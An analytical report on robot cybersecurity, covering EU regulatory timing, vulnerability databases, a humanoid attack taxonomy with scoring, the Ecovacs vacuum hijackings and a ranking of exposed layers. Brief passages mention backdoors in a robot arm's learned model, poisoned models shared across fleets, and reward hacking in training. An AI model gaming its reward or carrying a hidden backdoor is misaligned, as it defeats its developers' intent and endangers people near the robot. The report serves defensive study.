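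Four industry associations asked for the cybersecurity requirements to start on 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, a broader EU law on the security of digital products, takes full effect. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they estimate that compliance will cost more than €1 million per platform design, and an extra €5 million for some manufacturers. They have an interest in giving high estimates, but their complaint about the late standard is reasonable, because a manufacturer that receives the technical details in October has about three months to redesign a product, test it and have it assessed.

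The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay. It argued that the danger of remote access to machines was not new, and that companies that had not prepared by then would not use the extra time. In April 2026 the Commission told the expert group that it did not foresee a delay.

The new requirements concern safety, so they do not cover a robot that only spies on people or delivers to the wrong ward. They apply only to machines that manufacturers place on the market from 20 January 2027. MiR robots shipped before June 2020 remain under the old directive, and their protection depends on whether the owner has changed the password.

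## Which layers are most exposed?

The most exposed layer may differ depending on whether exposure means the number of known flaws, how easily strangers can reach the layer, or how much damage a successful attack does. For example, a hospital robot's status page might have ten known flaws that reveal only the battery level, while its safety controller has a single flaw that lets the robot run into a patient.

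Counts of known flaws are the easiest evidence to find, but they depend heavily on which products researchers examine and which findings a database accepts.

### The database of December 2026

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a free public database on 2 December 2026. It lists known security flaws in robots and drones, and in the AI software that they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

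| Records | Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,134 assessed | An attacker could use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
| 1,134 assessed | The attacker had to touch the hardware | 8 | 0.7% |
| 255 robot-specific | The flaw worked over a network without a login or any action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| 255 robot-specific | There was confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
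| 255 robot-specific | The flaw could have serious physical safety effects | 81 | 31.8% |

Outside the first two rows, 229 records remain. Most are probably flaws that an attacker can use only after getting some access to the machine or persuading a user to open a file.

If the 1,134 records include the 255 robot-specific ones, robots account for less than a quarter of the total, and the 79.1% figure mostly describes drones and AI software. The 65.5% figure is more informative for robots. It is also stricter, because it excludes flaws that require a login.

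Of the 255 robot flaws on record, 167 need no login or user action and 128 have no confirmed fix. At least 167 + 128 − 255 = 40 flaws, or about 16%, must therefore belong to both groups, meaning that they can be exploited without a login or user action and may still be unrepaired. The 81 flaws with serious safety effects could all be among the 167 easily reached ones, but there may also be no overlap, since 167 + 81 = 248 is less than 255. The published totals therefore cannot show whether the flaws that are easiest to reach are also the most harmful.

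For AI software, 90% of records had a confirmed fix. Part of the gap between AI software and robots may exist because robot fixes are harder to confirm. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see the corrected code, while a robot manufacturer can fix a flaw without announcing it. But even a confirmed fix protects only the robots that receive it, and some older MiR robots may still have their default passwords.

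The group says that the 81 safety ratings are its own analysis and that nobody has confirmed them with attacks. The figures on where an attacker must be also do not identify the layer that fails. In 2018, for example, a flaw in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, let a specially made picture corrupt a program's memory. That flaw is in perception software, but an attacker might deliver the picture over a network.

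### Who chose the records

Modern Robotics & A.I. describes the records as publicly disclosed weaknesses but does not give the rules for selecting them, and those rules can determine the total. In October 2026 a group of shipping and security organizations launched a database of flaws relevant to ships and ports. Only 37 of its nearly 30,000 records concern products made specifically for maritime use (Kovacs, 2026, *Maritime Coalition Launches Free Vulnerability Database for Ship and Port Systems*). The rest are flaws in general software and equipment that ships and ports may also use. A robot database could grow just as large if it included every flaw in the Linux operating system, but most of its records would then have little to do with robots.

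VicOne, the security company behind the robot dog demonstration, helped build the robot database. It is also more than an ordinary sponsor of the Robotic Hacking Community. The community's profile on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions, names the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as its organizers. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral". The community may be neutral towards robot manufacturers, but VicOne has a commercial interest in the results. According to The Robot Report, its business is helping robot makers and operators find cyber risks and protect their systems.

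According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, VicOne is also authorised to assign CVE numbers to flaws in robot software, firmware and hardware, and in AI systems that control physical behaviour. It can therefore find a flaw, number it and help list it in a database. The database probably reflects the products and kinds of flaw that VicOne's researchers know best, though the arrangement is not improper and few others may be willing to do the work.

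The database is open, so outsiders can recount how many flaws require a login to exploit. The safety ratings are harder to check because two analysts could disagree about whether a false speed command would injure anyone if the robot's safety controller is working.

### An older database

Alias Robotics had started a similar project seven years earlier. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) argued that the general CVE list was a poor guide to robot vulnerabilities. A search for "robot" returned 43 entries, while a search for "Robot Operating System" returned 892, mostly unrelated to robotics.

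Their own database contained 110 vulnerabilities, including 61 in products made by ABB, a robot arm manufacturer. Fanuc, another large robot arm manufacturer, had six, as did Vecna, which makes wheeled robots. These counts are a poor measure of how secure each company's robots were relative to the others. ABB has a wide range of products, and companies that pay for security research and publish the results have more flaws on record. Some of the ABB entries also concerned general factory equipment.

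Mayoral Vilches and colleagues checked their figures for four kinds of bias:

- Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to test. The database was small, so a few studies of one manufacturer could dominate it.
- Publication bias comes from what they choose to report. Researchers mostly published serious flaws, and the database had few minor ones.
- Abstraction bias comes from how a database divides flaws into records. The Robot Vulnerability Database gives a flaw in a shared component one record, however many manufacturers use that component.
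- Measurement bias comes from errors in assessing a flaw. Many reports lacked the detail needed to reproduce the problem.

By convention, a flaw with no reported severity gets the maximum score. This made small manufacturers look especially bad, because researchers had less reason to finish assessing their products. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues therefore drew a second chart that gave unrated flaws the minimum score. They also objected that the standard severity score ignores how a robot interacts with people, so alongside it they used a robot-specific score that gives more weight to safety and less to data.

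The Robot Vulnerability Database later supplied entries for the official CVE list. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020), for example, began as a record in the database about a MiR robot interface that let outsiders copy data such as indoor maps. Alias Robotics assigned the CVE number itself, so VicOne is not the only company that finds, numbers and lists flaws.

The increase from 110 vulnerabilities in 2019 to 255 robot records in 2026 is not a reliable growth rate, because the databases may use different rules. Dividing either total by the number of robots in use would not give the risk per robot, because one record may cover a single laboratory model or a million vacuums.

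### Seven layers of a humanoid

Academic papers give a different picture from flaw databases. In another *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) searched for research on the security of humanoid, social and service robots. They narrowed 530 papers to 89, from which they collected 39 attacks and 35 defences, and sorted these into seven layers:

| Layer | What it includes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
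| Physical | Hardware, power and firmware | 5 |
| Sensing and perception | Lidar, cameras and motion sensors | 5 |
| Data processing | Timing, memory and the combination of sensor data | 4 |
| Middleware | Messages between programs | 4 |
| Decision-making | Learned models, planning and control settings | 11 |
| Application | Task scripts, remote interfaces and updates | 5 |
| Social interface | Speech, gestures and people's trust | 5 |

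Decision-making has by far the most attacks, with 11, partly because of how Surve and colleagues sorted them. One is malicious software updates, which could also belong to the application layer. Another is reward hacking, in which a robot finds an unintended way to score well in training, but this needs no attacker. Two more rely on the same experiment, a backdoor in a robot arm's model. Removing software updates and reward hacking and counting that experiment once would leave eight attacks, still more than in any other layer.

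Going by the review's descriptions, researchers had demonstrated only about six of the 39 attacks on a humanoid. Most of the others come from work on cars, drones, robot arms or general computer equipment. Surve and colleagues reason that humanoids with similar parts would have similar weaknesses.

The review also scores three real robots. Each attack gets a weight, which is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each defence gets a rating for how well it works against that attack, multiplied by a rating for how fully the robot uses it. If the result for defence *j* against attack *i* is *εᵢⱼ*, the robot's total protection against the attack is:

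*κᵢ* = 1 − Π (1 − *εᵢⱼ*)

Π is the product of the terms for all the defences. The robot's score is the average of *κᵢ* across all the attacks that apply to it, with more serious attacks weighted more heavily.

If a defence has a capability of 0.75 and the robot has half implemented it, the defence blocks 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of the attack. Two such defences together block 1 − 0.625² = 61%. If this attack has a weight of 0.4 and the only other attack, which the robot blocks completely, has a weight of 0.1, the robot scores (0.4 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.5 = 69%.

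| Robot | Maker and use | Score | Main weaknesses in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Agility Robotics; warehouse work | 79.5% | Reward hacking; interference with timing |
| G1 EDU | Unitree; research and teaching | 48.9% | Unauthorized access to interfaces; tampering with running software; attacks on models |
| Pepper | SoftBank; greeting and talking to people | 39.9% | Replayed messages; denial of service; manipulated memory buffers |

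Surve and colleagues based the scores on datasheets, manufacturers' documentation and a standard deployment scenario, and did not attack the robots. A manufacturer that describes its protections well could therefore score higher than one with equally good protections but poor documentation. The researchers also warn against using the scores to rank robots with different abilities, since a simple robot may score well just because it lacks vulnerable parts.

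The formula probably makes robots with many defences look safer than they are, because it assumes that each defence works independently, which is untrue of defences that share a password. The researchers varied their ratings by up to 25% in 1,000 simulations, and the scores changed by only a few points, but the simulations didn't test the assumption of independence.

Later events offer a rough check on the review's result for the G1 EDU. The review identified unauthorized access to the robot's interfaces as a weakness, and Laflamme later took control of it through its Bluetooth and network connections. The review did not identify his route through Unitree's cloud service, which a datasheet probably would not show.

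### What carries over to wheeled robots

Pepper is the most relevant of the three robots because it has a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. Researchers cited by Surve and colleagues found that it sent unencrypted camera images and sound over Wi-Fi. Its control interface also lacked authentication, so attackers could use the cameras and disable safety functions. A wheeled delivery robot with the same software would have the same flaws, because none of them depends on Pepper's arms or face.

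The social attacks also apply to autonomous mobile robots. In one study, a Pepper robot got into secure areas by following people through doors, and persuaded all the participants to plug in unknown USB devices. Hospital staff may hold a door for a delivery robot just as readily, especially if they see one every day.

A robot's sensors can also leak information. The review describes an experiment in which a robot vacuum's lidar worked as a microphone by detecting the tiny vibrations that speech causes in nearby objects. For fleets, it cites a test in which one malicious participant overloaded a cloud service shared by several robots. The service lost 35% of its messages, and the robots slowed to 4 or 5 cm a second.

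Attacks that make legged robots fall do not transfer well to wheeled robots. In one experiment, a small humanoid fell over when competing work on the processor delayed its balance program, which had to run 1,000 times a second. In another, small disturbances in the motion readings made a four-legged robot fall in 87% of trials. A wheeled robot with the same faults might steer badly, but it would stay upright. Sabouri rates wheeled robots as able to tolerate false sensor data for more than 500 ms, while four-legged robots may lose their balance in less than 50 ms.

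Wheeled robots can do more damage in a collision than faster legged robots, because they are often heavier. Sabouri calculates that a 50 kg four-legged robot moving at 3 m/s has 225 joules of kinetic energy. A wheeled robot that weighs 300 kg with its load has 338 joules at half that speed (½ × 300 × 1.5²).

Defences are also more mature for some layers than for others. Sabouri rates protections for communications at 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical maturity, so many are already in use. Most defences for perception and for the human operator rate only 3 to 5, which means they are largely experimental. These ratings come from a survey of four-legged robots, but only 15 of its roughly 130 sources tested such robots directly. The rest covered drones, cars and other machines, or were manufacturers' documents and advisories, so the difference in maturity probably applies to wheeled robots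 as well.

### What flaw counts leave out

A CVE normally identifies a mistake in a particular product, such as a missing password check, and often lists the affected software versions. This format does not fit a lidar that accepts an attacker's laser pulse, because the weakness comes from how the sensor works and may affect every lidar model without pulse fingerprints. There may be no faulty version to list and no update to install. A printed pattern that causes a learned model to make errors has the same problem, since it may work on several models and stop working on one of them after it is retrained.

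Researchers usually describe attacks on sensors and models in papers, while attacks on networks and servers also appear in vulnerability databases. In the humanoid review, sensing and decision-making account for 16 of the 39 attacks, or 41%. A database of only CVEs would miss most of these, so a low flaw count in one is weak evidence that sensors or models are secure.

Academic papers have the opposite bias. A researcher who fails to deceive a sensor may have nothing to publish, and conference reviewers find a new attack on a learned model more interesting than another default password. Published success rates can also be much higher than those on real products. When Wang and colleagues tested attacks on traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. Databases therefore probably understate attacks on sensors and models, while papers may overstate how well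 such attacks work.

The number of flaws reported in both kinds of source also depends on who has looked for them. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2017 study that examined just over a dozen robots and found nearly 50 flaws. If the same researchers had tested twice as many robots, they might have found about twice as many flaws, even though robots in general would have been no less secure. AI tools that find flaws faster will probably raise the totals too, particularly for products whose software anyone can download.

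### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-known hijackings of household robots took place in May 2024. In October 2024, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that strangers had taken over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities. In Minnesota, an attacker shouted racist abuse through a vacuum's speaker in front of the owner's family. In Los Angeles, another vacuum chased its owner's dog.

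Ecovacs attributed the Minnesota case to credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. That does not fully explain how they got past the camera's PIN. Security researchers had already found that only the phone app checked the PIN, so an attacker with a modified app could skip it. Aethon's hospital robot server had the same kind of flaw, leaving security checks to the user's browser.

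The Ecovacs attackers used the layer that takes the least equipment to reach. They did not need a laser or a poisoned model, and they did not have to be within radio range. Their approach fits the prediction in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) that attackers will probably target credentials, cloud services and update channels.

Few other criminal attacks on mobile robots seem to be on public record. Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented attack on a humanoid when they wrote their review. No public evidence shows that criminals used the Shark vacuum flaw. *openrobotics Vulnerabilities*, a page that compiles public records, lists 34 CVEs since 2020 for Open Robotics, which maintains ROS. Public attack code exists for 22 of them, but none appears in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

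That record is only partly reassuring, because it can miss attacks. Logging in with a stolen password does not exploit a CVE, so the Ecovacs hijackings would not necessarily appear in CISA's catalogue. An owner may mistake an attack for a fault, and a company may repair a robot without investigating why it stopped. Spying is even harder to notice, because the robot can keep working normally while it sends images to a stranger. The Minnesota attack became known because the intruder wanted the family to hear it.

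The attacks on more than 100 American water systems in July 2026 show that criminals or hostile states will target physical equipment they can reach online. The list of robot attacks may therefore be short more because fewer robots are exposed and attackers lack a motive than because robots are well protected. The list is too short to estimate how likely an attack is, or to rank all the layers by how often criminals use them.

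### Comparing the layers

The table brings together the evidence on each layer. "Robots at once" means the number that a single successful attack could affect.

| Layer | Attacker's position | Equipment | Robots at once | Worst result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | In range of the sensor | Mirror, radio, sound source or laser; some cost over $1,000 | Usually one | The robot misjudges its position or misses an obstacle | Good for test vehicles; weak for working indoor robots |
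| Learned models | In view of the camera, or in the model's supply chain | A printed sheet; access to training data for a backdoor | One, or every robot with a poisoned model | The robot carries out a harmful plan | Good for robot arms; weak for mobile robots |
| Wireless links | In radio range | Phone or laptop | One, and possibly others nearby | Root access to the robot | Strong, mainly from legged robots |
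| Middleware | On the robot's network | Laptop | Every unprotected robot on the network | Direct control of the motors | Strong |
| Fleet servers and cloud accounts | Often anywhere online | Computer, and sometimes one purchased robot | A whole site or region | Control of many robots, or spying through them | Strong, including real attacks on individual vacuums |
| Updates | On the update server or the route to the robot | Computer; also the signing key if robots check signatures | Every robot that installs the update | Lasting control of a fleet | Moderate: missing checks confirmed, but no mass attack shown |
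| Safety controller | On a connected internal network, or at the robot | Laptop | Usually one | The robot hits a person without stopping | Strong for the MiR100; weak for other models |

These entries support a ranking under each meaning of "most exposed", where 1 is the most exposed. The ranks are judgements because no database covers all seven layers in the same way. The three network layers tie for first on known flaws because the published totals do not separate them.

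| Layer | Most known flaws | Easiest to reach | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet servers and cloud accounts | 1 (tied) | 1 | 2 |
| Wireless links | 1 (tied) | 2 | 5 |
| Middleware | 1 (tied) | 4 | 4 |
| Updates | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Safety controller | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Learned models | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Sensors | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Updates move the most between the last two columns. They are difficult to reach because an attacker usually has to take over a server, intercept a download or steal a key. But a malicious update can affect every robot that accepts it and remain after a restart. The safety controller also rises sharply because it is often the last protection against a collision.

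Learned models rank third for ease of access because anyone in the same corridor as a robot can hold up a printed image. But this attack works only on robots whose models respond to such images, and it usually affects one robot for a short time. A backdoor in a model that many robots share would do more damage, but the attacker would first have to gain access to the training process.

Sensors rank last for known flaws partly because databases omit them. Their low rank for damage is also uncertain. If someone showed that a false signal could hide a person from a certified safety scanner, sensors would rank alongside the safety controller.

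The order under "worst result" gives more weight to attacks that affect many robots. If the only concern is injury to someone beside one robot, the safety controller ranks first and a cloud takeover ranks well below it, because an independent safety controller should still stop the robot. The cloud account is the greater worry for a household vacuum, which is too light to do much harm in a collision but has a camera in the living room.

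Fleet servers and cloud accounts rank first or second in every column, so they are the most exposed layer overall for connected robots. The ranking changes if a hospital keeps its fleet server on a well-protected internal network. An attacker on the internet must then get into that network first, and the robot's Wi-Fi or Bluetooth may become the easiest way in.
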